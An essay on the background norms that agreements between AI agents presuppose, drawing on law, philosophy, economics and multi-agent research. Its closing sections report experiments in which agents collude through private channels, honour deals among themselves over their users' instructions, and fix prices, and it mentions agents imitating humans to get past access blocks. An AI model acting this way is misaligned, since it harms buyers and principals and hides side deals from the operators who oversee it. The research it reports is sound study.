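# The norms that agreements between AI agents must take for granted

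## What is a background norm, and how does it differ from a term of a deal?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step human direction. Most today run on language models. Some agents now buy and sell. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 of the company's employees haggled in ordinary English and struck 186 deals over real belongings. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its mandate is the authority and limits that the principal gives it. An agreement is a set of terms that two or more agents accept and that others expect them to keep. The word "contract" fits when something, such as a court or a trading platform, enforces the agreement.

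Every agreement relies on shared standards that it did not create, called background norms. Two agents that settle a price, for example, take for granted that a promise creates some obligation and that some ways of getting a better price are not allowed. Between people, these norms come from upbringing, trade custom and law. It is much less clear where they come from when the parties are software systems from different companies. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on part of that question.

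### An order for coffee

A café owner tells her agent to restock on coffee for no more than 850 dollars, because a wholesaler offers the same amount of similar beans at that price. Her agent contacts a local roaster's agent, which will not accept less than 720 dollars because the roaster has another buyer at that price. These fallbacks are the parties' disagreement points, meaning what each gets if they make no deal. After a few messages, the two agents settle on 40 kilograms of espresso beans for 800 dollars, delivered on Monday.

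Price, quantity and date are all that they negotiated. They also relied on at least four things that neither of them mentioned:

- Acceptance binds. Once the café's agent has written "agreed", the roaster's agent turns the other buyer away, which would be foolish if "agreed" meant "unless something cheaper turns up before Monday".
- "Delivered" means the same to both. The driver could leave the sacks on the pavement at five in the morning, or carry them in and wait for a signature.
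- Neither agent may hack the other. The roaster's agent might have got more than 800 dollars by breaking into the café's systems and reading the 850-dollar limit.
- Someone pays if the café's customers fall ill. Suppose the beans carry mould. The customers are third parties: the deal affects them, and they had no part in making it.

### Terms, norms and conventions

A norm is a standard of conduct to which others may hold you. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, describe it as a legitimate expectation that one autonomous party has of another, and they sort norms into four types. The café's deal could include all four. The roaster has a commitment to deliver once the café has paid. A prohibition might bar the café from reselling the beans under its own label. An authorization might let the roaster's driver use the back entrance. And the café might hold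 a power to cancel with two days' notice. Using that power changes the norms by ending the roaster's commitment, whereas the driver's use of the back entrance leaves them unchanged. Powers and authorizations can still be hard to distinguish. Haque and Singh write that a right to terminate usually counts as a power, yet one of the ChatGPT answers they present as correct labels such a right an authorization.

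On their account, a contract is mainly a set of norms. If that is right, the terms of a deal are norms too, and they must differ from background norms in where they come from. The two agents created the duty to deliver 40 kilograms on Monday, and they could just as easily have agreed on 30 kilograms on Tuesday. The rule against hacking did not come from their agreement, so the roaster's agent would have been wrong to break in even if the talks had failed.

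Whether a norm is background therefore depends on the deal. Suppose the café and the roaster signed a framework agreement in January that defined "delivered" as "inside the back door". That definition is a term of the January agreement, but it is background for every weekly order that follows, because the order relies on it and did not create it. The same goes for the rulebook of an online marketplace, which the operator drafted and which buyers and sellers take as given in each sale.

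Some background norms are conventions. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, where some other regularity would have served as well. For example, "delivered" could mean left on the pavement or left at the back door, provided that both sides have the same meaning in mind. Once they do, neither gains by departing from it. The rule against hacking is different because each agent might gain by breaking it while the other keeps it, so a shared understanding of the rule does not by itself give either one a reason to comply. Software agents can arrive at a convention by trial and error, but they need a further reason to follow a norm when they could gain by breaking it.

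### How background norms enter a deal

In law, express terms are those the parties state, such as the price, quantity and date in the coffee order. An implied term is part of the deal although nobody stated it, and the obvious one here is that the beans are fit to drink. Background norms can enter an agreement as implied terms, as when a general standard about selling food becomes a duty that this roaster owes to this café. Not all background norms become implied terms. The rule against hacking governs the bargaining and applies whether or not the parties reach a deal.

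Background rules also differ in how far the parties can change them. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies whatever they agree. The same provision can be a default in some cases and mandatory in others. Under the French Civil Code in its nineteenth-century form, a seller was liable for hidden defects in the goods, and could exclude that liability by agreement only if he did not know of the defects. A roaster who had seen mould on his beans would therefore have remained liable for it, even if the café had agreed to buy them without a guarantee.

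All this machinery exists because contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not specify what should happen in every circumstance. The coffee order does not cover a roasting machine breaking down on Sunday night. Even a one-line order for a hundred pounds of peas, an example from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

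### Content, means and responsibility

The background norms of an agreement between agents fall into three groups.

Norms of permitted content limit what a deal may contain. If the roaster's agent offers 50 dollars off for the purchase histories of the café's customers, both agents may like the trade, but the histories are not simply theirs to trade. Norms of legitimate means limit how an agent may get a deal. They rule out the break-in, and perhaps also inventing a rival buyer at 820 dollars, though people disagree about how much bluffing is fair. Limits of responsibility settle who answers for harm, such as the harm to the sick customers or the bill when an agent orders 400 kilograms instead of 40.

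The groups are worth separating because a deal can pass one test and fail another. The content of an ordinary coffee purchase is unobjectionable even if one side used stolen information to get its price. Two agents can also bargain honestly over harmless-looking beans that then make a dozen people ill, with nobody clearly liable. All three groups depend on the other two assumptions in the example, that acceptance binds and that "delivered" has a shared meaning, because a deal can't be tested until it is clear that the agents have one and what its words mean.

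### What people in business leave unsaid

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that "in a contract not everything is contractual". This translation is reproduced in *Social Laws Part 10*, an essay that covers his dispute with the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who saw contract essentially as exchange between individuals. Durkheim replied that wherever a contract exists, society regulates it. The law decides who is competent to contract and which purposes are illicit, and the Civil Code bound the parties to whatever equity, usage or law attached to an obligation of that kind, as well as to what they had written. He added that custom also regulates contracts, without any code, most visibly in the professions. Durkheim therefore saw the law of contract as the foundation of private agreements rather than a useful supplement to them.

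It does not follow that law must supply these background norms. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Stewart Macaulay, a law teacher at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about how businesses dealt with one another. He separated four matters that the parties to an exchange can plan: what each is to do, what happens if circumstances change, what happens if someone performs badly, and whether the law will enforce the deal. The parties may have planned each matter explicitly, shared a tacit understanding of it, held conflicting unspoken assumptions about it, or never thought about it.

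The coffee order has an example at every level. The price is explicit. Both agents tacitly understand that acceptance is binding. "Delivered" may well hide a clash, if the roaster means to the pavement and the café means to the back door. Neither agent thought about mould. A background norm does a different job in each of the last three cases. It only spells out a tacit understanding that both sides already had. When their understandings clash, it has to choose between them, and when neither side has thought about the matter, it supplies an answer that neither had.

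Macaulay found that companies planned the first matter much more carefully than the others. Buyers sent purchase orders with dense terms on the back, and sellers replied with acknowledgment forms that had different terms. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed said that the terms often conflicted, and that they treated the purchase as complete anyway unless a term was really objectionable. One large packaging maker checked its orders from sample days in four years and found that it had reached no agreement on terms and conditions, or had formed no binding contract at all, in 75 per cent of the 1953 orders and 59.5 per cent of the 1956 orders.

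Macaulay explained that business went on regardless partly because the people who wrote and read specifications knew the customs of their industries, which filled the gaps. He also found that nearly everyone accepted two norms: you keep your commitments, and you make a good product and stand behind it.

Macaulay's findings on cancelled orders are the most useful for the café. In law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller his expenses so far and his lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to put up with this. So acceptance did bind in these trades, but more loosely than the law provided, and an agent that knew only contract law would have misunderstood its counterpart.

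Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned of sampling bias. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, many made machinery, and none made food. The economist Matthew Braham published a critical reassessment in 2000. In the *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, a series on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, Macaulay replies that Braham misunderstood the argument and that many later studies of manufacturers and their suppliers largely support it. Macaulay is judging his own work here, but the central finding, that firms trade successfully even when they leave terms unsettled, does not depend on the exact percentages.

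The pressures that upheld those norms may not apply to software agents. Macaulay's salesmen and purchasing agents had sometimes dealt with each other for 25 years. They wanted the next order, and they heard the gossip about firms that let customers down. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that a language-model agent is typically created for one task and disappears after it, so punishing the agent itself achieves nothing. The café and the roaster still have reputations to lose, but their agents may not.

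### From fixed formats to free text

Computer scientists took up the language of contracts in 1980, when Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* used it to describe how a network of processors could divide up a problem without a central controller. A processor with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it to the others, with a deadline and the conditions a bidder must meet. Idle processors rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and hand out parts of it in the same way. In Smith's main example, processors without sensors use this procedure to recruit sensor stations for a map of vehicle traffic, and each bid lists the station's position and instruments.

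The Contract Net shows the difference between a norm and a protocol in the narrow sense, the technical format in which agents exchange messages. Smith's format gives each bid a slot for the bidder's capabilities, but leaves the user to decide what should go into the slots for a given problem. The format does not determine whether a bid obliges the bidder to do the work. Smith separately decided that bids are binding, so a processor with several bids out might win several tasks and have to queue them. He chose what looks like the most basic norm of contracting for an engineering reason. An earlier system had let processors refuse an award, and each refusal would have required extra messages.

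The designer of the contract net protocol could set its rules alone because all the processors served one purpose and followed one design. That setting needs no norm against hacking and no rule about who compensates whom. When the bidders are rivals, even binding bids need support, because a self-interested bidder has reason to bid on everything and carry out only the most profitable jobs. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol with a price that a contractor pays for backing out.

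Ye and Tan trace the protocols that agents use today back to Smith's system. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and outside data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers find one another and communicate. Both standardise connection, but Ye and Tan object that neither limits how much money or computing an agent may use. The protocols also don't supply the norms of a bargain. Agent2Agent can carry the café's "agreed" to the roaster without error, but it doesn't settle whether the café now owes 800 dollars.

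Unlike Smith's processors, agents that bargain in free text have dispositions, which are tendencies a language model has learned from human writing and from further training by its maker. A model may seldom lie, for example, and may treat a deal as binding. A disposition is easy to mistake for a norm because the behaviour can look identical. Suppose the roaster's agent usually tells the truth but this time does not. Someone who knew only its disposition has made a bad prediction. But if a norm of honesty holds between the two agents, the café has a complaint, and perhaps a claim to its money back.

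An agent may also be given a standard and lack the disposition to keep it. Ye and Tan cite experiments in which language models were instructed to limit the length of their reasoning and often exceeded the limit when it was tight. A limit on reasoning is a minor matter compared with a duty of honesty, and the models had no rival at whose expense they could gain. Still, the roaster's agent usually won't have seen the café's instructions, and even if it had, it couldn't infer from a rule in them that the café's agent would follow it.

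## Why can agents not negotiate every norm they rely on?

An agent that cannot count on its counterpart to follow a rule could ask the counterpart to agree to it. The café's agent might start by proposing that neither side invents rival offers, that "delivered" means inside the back door, and that the roaster pays if the beans make anyone ill. Software can negotiate at little cost and without tiring, so two agents could settle far more in advance than two people would. But these clauses help the café only if its counterpart's acceptance binds the roaster. Adding a clause that says so would not help, because that clause would also have to be accepted by the same counterpart.

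### The regress

Suppose the agents try to supply it anyway.

1. They agree on 40 kilograms for 800 dollars. The agreement binds only if there is a norm that agreements of this kind bind.
2. They negotiate that norm too, and sign a master agreement under which anything their agents accept is binding.
3. The master agreement is also an agreement, so it binds only if there is a norm that master agreements bind.
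4. They could sign another agreement about master agreements, and the same question would arise about that one.

If one agreement makes a contract binding, something must make that agreement binding too. Unless this chain goes on forever, it ends at a norm that binds the parties although they never agreed to it. A clause declaring the contract binding can't replace that norm, because the clause has no force unless the contract already does. Two contracts that each declare the other binding can't replace it either, since anyone could write such a pair without creating an obligation.

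For example, in international law, every treaty in force binds its parties under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). But the convention is itself a treaty, so using Article 26 to explain why it is binding would be circular. International lawyers generally avoid this circularity by treating the rule as a much older custom that the convention only wrote down.

The regress shows only that agents can't negotiate all their norms at once, because every agreement relies on some norm that it did not create. Each norm may still be negotiable in a different agreement. The café and the roaster can negotiate the meaning of "delivered" while relying on the norm that acceptance binds. Their governments can negotiate when acceptance binds while relying on the norm that treaties bind.

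### Hume and Hobbes

The philosopher David Hume used the regress in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), an essay against the theory that people must obey their government because they have promised to. Supporters of the theory, he wrote, are embarrassed when someone asks "why we are bound to keep our word". They can answer that society needs people to keep their word. But society also needs people to obey the law, so the same answer would justify obedience without a promise.

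Eight years earlier Hume had argued, in the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* titled *Of the obligation of promises*, that "I promise" creates an obligation only where people already have a convention that it does. He reached this conclusion by asking what a person's mind does when he promises. Resolving to act isn't enough, because a resolution puts nobody under an obligation. The person need not want to act, since people can bind themselves to things they dread. He can't be willing the act itself, because the will affects only present actions and a promise concerns the future. The remaining possibility was that he wills the obligation, which Hume also thought impossible. In his theory of morals, a person has an obligation when neglecting an act would displease people in a particular way, and nobody can change such feelings by deciding to.

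Hume illustrates life without the convention of promising with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting together, but neither trusts the other to return the help, so each works alone and both lose their crops. They need a form of words with which one can assure the other that he will return the help. Once a community has such a form, anyone who uses it and then fails to perform "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again". Hume stops the regress by holding that people can start this practice without promising to. In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, two men row a boat together "without any promise or contract", because each benefits from pulling his oar as long as the other pulls too.

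Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed without a common power over both parties. A covenant in which each trusts the other to perform later is therefore void on any reasonable suspicion, and whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". In the next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes makes it a law of nature that people perform their covenants, but he holds that covenants become valid only once a civil power can enforce them.

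Hobbes's solution leads back to the regress. Later in *Leviathan*, people create the common power by covenanting with one another, and it is hard to see how that covenant could bind them before the power exists. Hume's rowers avoid this problem because they don't need a prior valid agreement. But a rower notices at once when his partner stops pulling, while a café that has paid in advance may not find out for a week that the other party has broken the deal. Hobbes is more persuasive about deals like the café's, at least between strangers.

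### Can a promise bind without any convention?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought that failing to do what you led someone to expect can be wrong even where there is no practice of promising. In *Promises and Practices* (1990), and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagined two strangers on opposite banks of a river. One man's spear and the other's boomerang have landed on the wrong sides. The first man leads the second to believe that if he throws the first man's weapon back, he will get his own in return. The second man throws it, and the first picks it up and walks away. Scanlon found this plainly wrong, though the two strangers have no practice of promising.

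He explained the wrong by a principle about assurance. Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, you know he wants to be sure of it, and you are both openly aware of all this, then you must do it unless he releases you or you have a special justification. Under this principle, the café's agent would wrong the roaster if it wrote "agreed", watched the roaster turn away its other buyer, and then bought elsewhere, even if the coffee trade had no custom against doing so.

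If Scanlon is right, Hume was wrong to think that promises need a convention. But the regress remains, because Scanlon's principle is a norm that the café and the roaster did not negotiate. It applies to them whether or not they accept it, and an agreement to adopt it would bind them only if some such principle already applied.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace also raise a circularity problem for the principle in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). The roaster can feel assured only if it has grounds to think that the café will perform. If the café's only reason to perform is its duty, and the duty arises only once the roaster feels assured, then neither the assurance nor the duty can come first. Hume had made a related point, arguing that people have no inclination to keep promises apart from their sense of duty.

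Language-model agents might be an exception. If tests show that a model nearly always goes through with its deals, the roaster has grounds for confidence that do not depend on any duty, and the circle is broken. But the model probably learned this tendency from the writing of people who already made and kept promises, so its reliability would still depend indirectly on the human practice.

Scanlon's principle also depends on what each side knows and intends, and people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. Hume's convention depends more on outward signs. He held that someone who makes a promise while secretly intending to break it is still bound, but someone who doesn't understand the words or is obviously joking is not. A marketplace for software agents could apply most of that test without settling what goes on inside them.

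### Repeated dealing

A deal may need no norm of promise-keeping if both sides gain by going through with it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Suppose the café sends its money and the roaster sends its beans at the same moment each week. The table shows how much each gains that week over making no deal, using the fallbacks of 850 and 720 dollars.

| | Roaster sends the beans | Roaster sends nothing |
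|---|---|---|
| Café pays | café +50, roaster +80 | café −800, roaster +800 |
| Café does not pay | café +850, roaster −720 | café 0, roaster 0 |

In a single week, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that they expect to trade again, and that each will stop forever if the other cheats. If *p* is the chance that another order follows each one, an honest roaster can expect to gain 80/(1 − *p*) dollars in all, against 800 dollars from cheating now. The roaster therefore gains at least as much from honesty when *p* is at least 0.9, or ten expected orders. The café makes less on each order and could steal more, so it needs about 17 expected orders.

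Hobbes relied on a similar calculation when he answered the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that a person who breaks faith can stay in a society only through other people's mistakes, and that it is unreasonable to count on those. This reply works better in a village than in a large market, where most traders will never hear of the breach. It also requires that the cheat cannot return under a new identity. An agent created for a single task has no reputation to protect, so the café would have to punish the roaster that the agent acted for, and it can do that only if it finds out whose agent it dealt with.

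The parties must also recognise cheating in the same way. If the roaster counts beans left on the pavement as delivered and the café doesn't, the café will punish an honest partner and trade will collapse. The calculation also leaves more than one stable arrangement. Enough future orders can sustain honest trade at almost any price between 720 and 850 dollars, and never trading is also stable, since neither side gains by being the only one to send anything. The two sides need something outside the calculation to settle on the same arrangement, such as a convention or a conversation in words they both understand.

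So agents that deal with each other repeatedly don't need a norm that promises are binding, but they still need shared meanings and stable identities.

### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, programs can read each other's code before acting. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analyzes a game, played only once, in which each player submits a program. The program receives the text of the other player's program as input and then makes its player's move.

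The café and the roaster could each submit the same short program, which sends what its owner owes if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise sends nothing. The texts match, so the trade goes through. If the roaster changes its program to keep the beans, the texts no longer match, so the café's program withholds the money and the roaster gains nothing, even if they trade only once. Tennenholtz showed that programs like these can support roughly every outcome that leaves each player no worse off than the other could force it to be.

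Comparing texts is brittle, because a stray space in one program would prevent cooperation. Later designs can cooperate with many differently written partners. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it.

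All of these designs still require the two sides to share an interpreter, a system that runs a given text the same way for both. The roaster also needs proof that the code it sees is the code the café will run. Special hardware can certify this, but both parties must then trust its manufacturer. The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because their "source code" includes billions of numerical weights, which companies often keep secret, and reading the weights does not reveal how the model will behave in a negotiation.

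The problem of choosing among outcomes also recurs. If one program accepts only 760 dollars and the other only 810, they will fail to trade even if both are perfectly trustworthy. The owners must coordinate before they submit their programs, and using program equilibrium to do so would raise the same problem one step earlier.

### Contracts that execute themselves

The remaining option is to let a machine carry out the agreement, so that neither party has a chance to break it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with language-model agents in a board game. Two copies of the same model start in one corner of a four-by-four board and earn 20 points for reaching the opposite corner, plus five for each chip they have left. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a coloured square. One player starts with red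 chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help.

In one version the players promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and nothing stops them from breaking the promise. Wyse and colleagues then added contracts. The agents negotiate for up to eight turns, a separate judge model turns their terms into a structured file, and both agents must accept it. From then on the game transfers the chips automatically, and a player who owes a chip and has none left immediately scores zero. In a looser version without the file, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covers the move. The researchers found that contracts could raise cooperation above the level reached with ordinary trading.

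The agents wrote their own terms, but they did not negotiate what made the terms effective. The researchers chose the judge, decided that accepting the file activates it, and set the penalty. When the agents traded points instead of chips, the researchers also capped each transfer at 20. An agent that objected to the judge had nobody to complain to. The experiment is good evidence that agents can use an institution someone else built, but it doesn't test whether they could build one themselves.

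Outside a laboratory, people can also reject what the machine has done. In June 2016 someone drained about 3.6 million ether, a digital currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain. The ether was then worth more than 50 million dollars. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it, and the code allowed the withdrawals. Most Ethereum users still switched in July to an altered ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept the original. The two groups disagreed about whether the code's result should stand, and running the code again could not settle that.

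### The case for negotiating nearly everything

Even if a few norms must be in place before agents can bargain, they might be able to negotiate nearly all the rest. The best argument for this comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) by the British economist Ronald Coase. Suppose smoke from a roastery costs the laundry next door 100 dollars a week, and a filter would cost 60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the roaster will buy the filter. If the roaster has a right to make smoke, the laundry will pay the roaster between 60 and 100 dollars to install it. The filter is installed in both cases because, when bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result whoever has the right. It therefore seems to matter little which rule the law picks.

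Bargaining between people is slow and expensive, which is why Coase's result seldom holds exactly. AI agents could change that. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can run many negotiations at once, and could start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. The paper builds on Coase's 1937 work on why firms exist. Combined with his 1960 argument, it suggests a world in which even the laundry's customers have agents negotiating for them, and few people are left out of agreements that affect them.

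That would be a large change, and it would let the people affected settle many questions that now need a general rule. But the bargain over the filter began with a right already assigned. Coase himself insisted that the law must first establish who is liable, since otherwise the parties have nothing to trade. The assignment also decides who pays, so the roaster and the laundry will each want the right even when they agree about the filter.

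If they tried to bargain over the assignment of rights too, each side's position would depend on what it could do if the talks failed. With no rights in place, the roaster could go on making smoke, and the laundry could cut the roaster's power cable or have its agent break into the roaster's ordering system. They might still reach a deal, but it would reflect how much damage each could do. Hobbes thought that people in this condition own nothing, because ownership begins only when there is a power to protect it.

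A current dispute over web access has the same structure. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents to read their pages. Charging makes sense only if a website's owner has the right to turn away agents that don't pay. Some owners have gone to court to keep agents out, but capable agents can imitate a human visitor and read the pages anyway. Until someone settles whether the owner has the right to refuse access, the owner and the agent can't tell which of them should pay the other.

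Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person could pose as many by creating false identities, and that when applications are easy to submit, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. They leave open who should bear the cost when an agent does harm. They do not claim that agents will bargain the rules away, and they conclude that the outcome depends on collective choices about agents, markets and regulation.

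In a model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, even a tiny drafting cost leaves the best contract incomplete. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains why. If a contract distinguishes ten grades of performance, an eleventh needs wording that separates it from the other ten. The number of distinctions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of grades, while each new grade improves fewer decisions. Agents may push the drafting cost close to zero, and Rinehart expects more detailed contracts if they do, but if the model is right, those contracts will still be incomplete.

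### Three tests for a norm that must come first

These arguments suggest three ways in which a norm can be one that an agreement must presuppose. The sorting is this reference's own.

**No agreement can exist without certain norms.** The parties need some rule or practice by which acceptance commits them, or at least leads each to expect performance. They also need words that mean the same thing to both. Hobbes argued that nobody can make a covenant with animals because they do not understand our speech and so cannot accept anything. These norms are logically necessary, since without them there is only an exchange of messages, but the particular rule can vary. Rinehart suspects that American courts would throw out a contract drafted by two AI agents, because state laws reserve legal drafting for lawyers. A legislature could change that rule, but the two agents could not change it by agreeing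 that their contract counts.

**Without the norm, consent does not count.** Hobbes held that if a robber makes you promise him money, you must pay until the civil law releases you, because you got your life in exchange. Hume held that you owe the robber nothing, although you would owe a surgeon the fee you promised him when wounded. He thought the two cases were similar in themselves and explained the difference by the public interest. Both positions are consistent, so the idea of an agreement does not settle whether a forced promise binds. In this test, "must" is therefore moral, but it is also practical, since few firms would send agents into a market where a deal obtained by hacking was enforceable. Two agents can agree to add rules of fair bargaining, but if one used a stolen password to get those rules accepted, the other can object that its consent to them does not count either.

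**The norm protects people who are not parties.** Hobbes described a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. If the servant keeps it, the stranger bears the loss, but the servant has wronged only the master, because he had no covenant with the stranger. By the same reasoning, a café customer who falls ill has no complaint under the coffee contract. The café and the roaster could add a promise to protect her, but unless another norm prevented it, they could cancel that promise the next day without asking her. Hobbes allowed private people to forgive one another's debts but not robberies, which he counted as injuries to the whole commonwealth. "Must" is again both moral and practical. A contract that ignores the customer is still a contract, but she has a strong objection to it, and a town may stop tolerating a market that keeps making people ill.

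A norm can meet more than one test. The ban on hacking, for example, protects both the café's consent and the customers whose records are on its computer. Other norms meet none of the tests, such as the exact meaning of "delivered". The agents need to share some meaning, but they can negotiate whether it is delivery to the pavement or to the back door.

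## What may agents not agree to do?

The café and the roaster can both be happy with a contract that makes the café's customers ill. Their consent shows that each expects to gain, but not how the contract affects people who weren't asked. A norm that protects those people therefore has to limit what the contract may contain, whatever the parties want.

### A cartel that suits its members

A cartel is an agreement between competing sellers to keep prices up. Suppose two market stalls sell identical bags of coffee, which cost them 2 dollars each. At a price of *p* dollars, the stalls together sell *Q* = 12 − *p* bags a day.

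If the stalls compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches 2 dollars, and customers buy ten bags. Economists measure the buyers' gain as consumer surplus, the most someone would have paid for each bag minus the price. The first bag is worth nearly 12 dollars to its buyer and the tenth only about 2, so the surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 dollars.

If the stalls' agents agree on a price instead, the joint profit is (*p* − 2)(12 − *p*), which is highest at 7 dollars.

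| Per day | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 7 |
| Bags sold | 10 | 5 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 25 |
| Buyers' surplus | 50 | 12.5 |
| Total | 50 | 37.5 |

The buyers lose 37.5 dollars, of which 25 goes to the sellers. The other 12.5 is lost to everyone, because the stalls no longer sell five bags for which people would have paid more than the cost. The people who go without are hard to find afterwards, since nobody records purchases that didn't happen.

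The buyers need a right to competing sellers before any bargaining starts. Without that right, Coase's argument about the smoky roastery suggests that they could pay the stalls 30 dollars a day to compete, since the buyers lose more from the cartel than the stalls gain. But each buyer would do best if the others paid, and paying the stalls not to do harm would give every group of sellers a reason to threaten a cartel.

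But an outsider's loss doesn't by itself make a deal wrong. When the roaster sold its beans to the café, the roaster's other buyer had to go without them. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competition profits from other people's disappointment, but that society gives the losers no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

One possible test is whether an agreement lowers the combined gains of everyone it affects. Forming the cartel lowers them, whereas a newcomer who breaks it raises them, because the two stalls lose 25 dollars and buyers gain 37.5. I doubt that this can be the only test, because the café's customers would have a complaint if its agent sold their purchase histories to a roaster, however much the roaster valued them.

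### Contracts that no court will enforce

A void contract has no legal effect. Courts treat a contract as void, or at least refuse to enforce it, if it is illegal or contrary to public policy. A contract is contrary to public policy, roughly, if enforcing it would damage an interest that the law protects for people in general. In *Everet v Williams* (1725), one English highwayman sued another for his share of the proceeds of their partnership. Both men had consented to the partnership, but it involved robbing travellers who had not. The court threw out the claim and fined the lawyers who had brought it.

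Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and its first example is price-fixing. Article 101(2) makes such agreements automatically void. The rule is mandatory, so the two stalls can't agree to waive it.

Because the cartel's agreement is void, a stall can't sue if the other drops its price to 6.99 dollars and takes nearly the whole 25 dollars of profit that day. But a cartel can still be self-enforcing. A stall that keeps to the agreement earns 12.5 dollars every day, while one that breaks it earns about 25 dollars once and then nothing, if the other responds by selling at cost. Two expected days of trade are therefore enough to give two stalls a reason to keep to the agreement. Eight sellers would need eight days, which is still fewer than the café and the roaster needed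 to keep to theirs.

Each stall could also leave a deposit with a program that pays it to the other stall if the depositor undercuts. The program would still pay out if a court refused to enforce the agreement. For reasons like this, the law does more than make such agreements void. The European Commission can also fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for taking part in a cartel.

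### Deals against a principal and deals in a stranger's name

The person harmed by an agreement may be the principal of one of the agents. Suppose the café's agent earns a good rating for every deal it closes. The roaster's agent offers to supply a fake rival quote of 845 dollars, so that the café's owner will accept 840 without asking questions, and the café's agent agrees. But it can consent for the owner only because she gave it a mandate, and a mandate to buy coffee doesn't authorize it to help a seller mislead her. Human purchasing agents sometimes take bribes from suppliers, and English law lets the employer cancel a contract obtained by bribery.

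In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for side deals in teams of agents whose operator had given them a shared goal, such as dividing up software tasks. The researchers gave two members of some teams a private channel, without suggesting they use it against the others, and compared these teams with ones that had only a public channel. A separate model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, but it did not reliably improve the pair's results relative to the rest of the team. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose ordinary actions.

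Even the talk may have been fairly innocent. A 2 on one of the rating scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a message the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion proposes avoiding duplicate work. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

But when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. In a simulated hospital, the researchers also told some coalitions to favour themselves without changing the hospital's overall result. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained, and the hospital did about as well as with honest teams. An operator who checked only the overall result would have missed these side deals. Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion, so an operator who can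 read the messages has a remedy.

The parties may also try to bind someone who never joined their agreement. The café and the roaster might agree that the café's customers give up any claim if they fall ill, or that the laundry next door will sign for deliveries on Mondays. The French Civil Code long provided that agreements take effect only between the parties and do not harm third parties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty likewise creates no obligations for a third state without its consent.

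A cartel raises prices whether or not the buyers accept it, but a clause that commits a laundry to something has no effect unless somebody treats the laundry as bound. When the parties are software agents, a platform may do this by executing whatever file they both accept. If the platform can charge the laundry's account, it needs a rule requiring the laundry's own consent first. The same issue arises when agents decide among themselves what happens to their principals' interests. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, some agents honoured a deal they had struck with one another instead of following their users' instructions.

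### How readily agents form cartels

Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game much like the one with the two coffee stalls. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Anthropic does not report how many games it ran or how far prices rose above cost, so the experiment shows that agents can collude easily but not how often they do.

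Auctions have produced similar behaviour. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round games with three buyers, three sellers and a message channel, and reports that every model tested used the channel to negotiate and enforce price floors.

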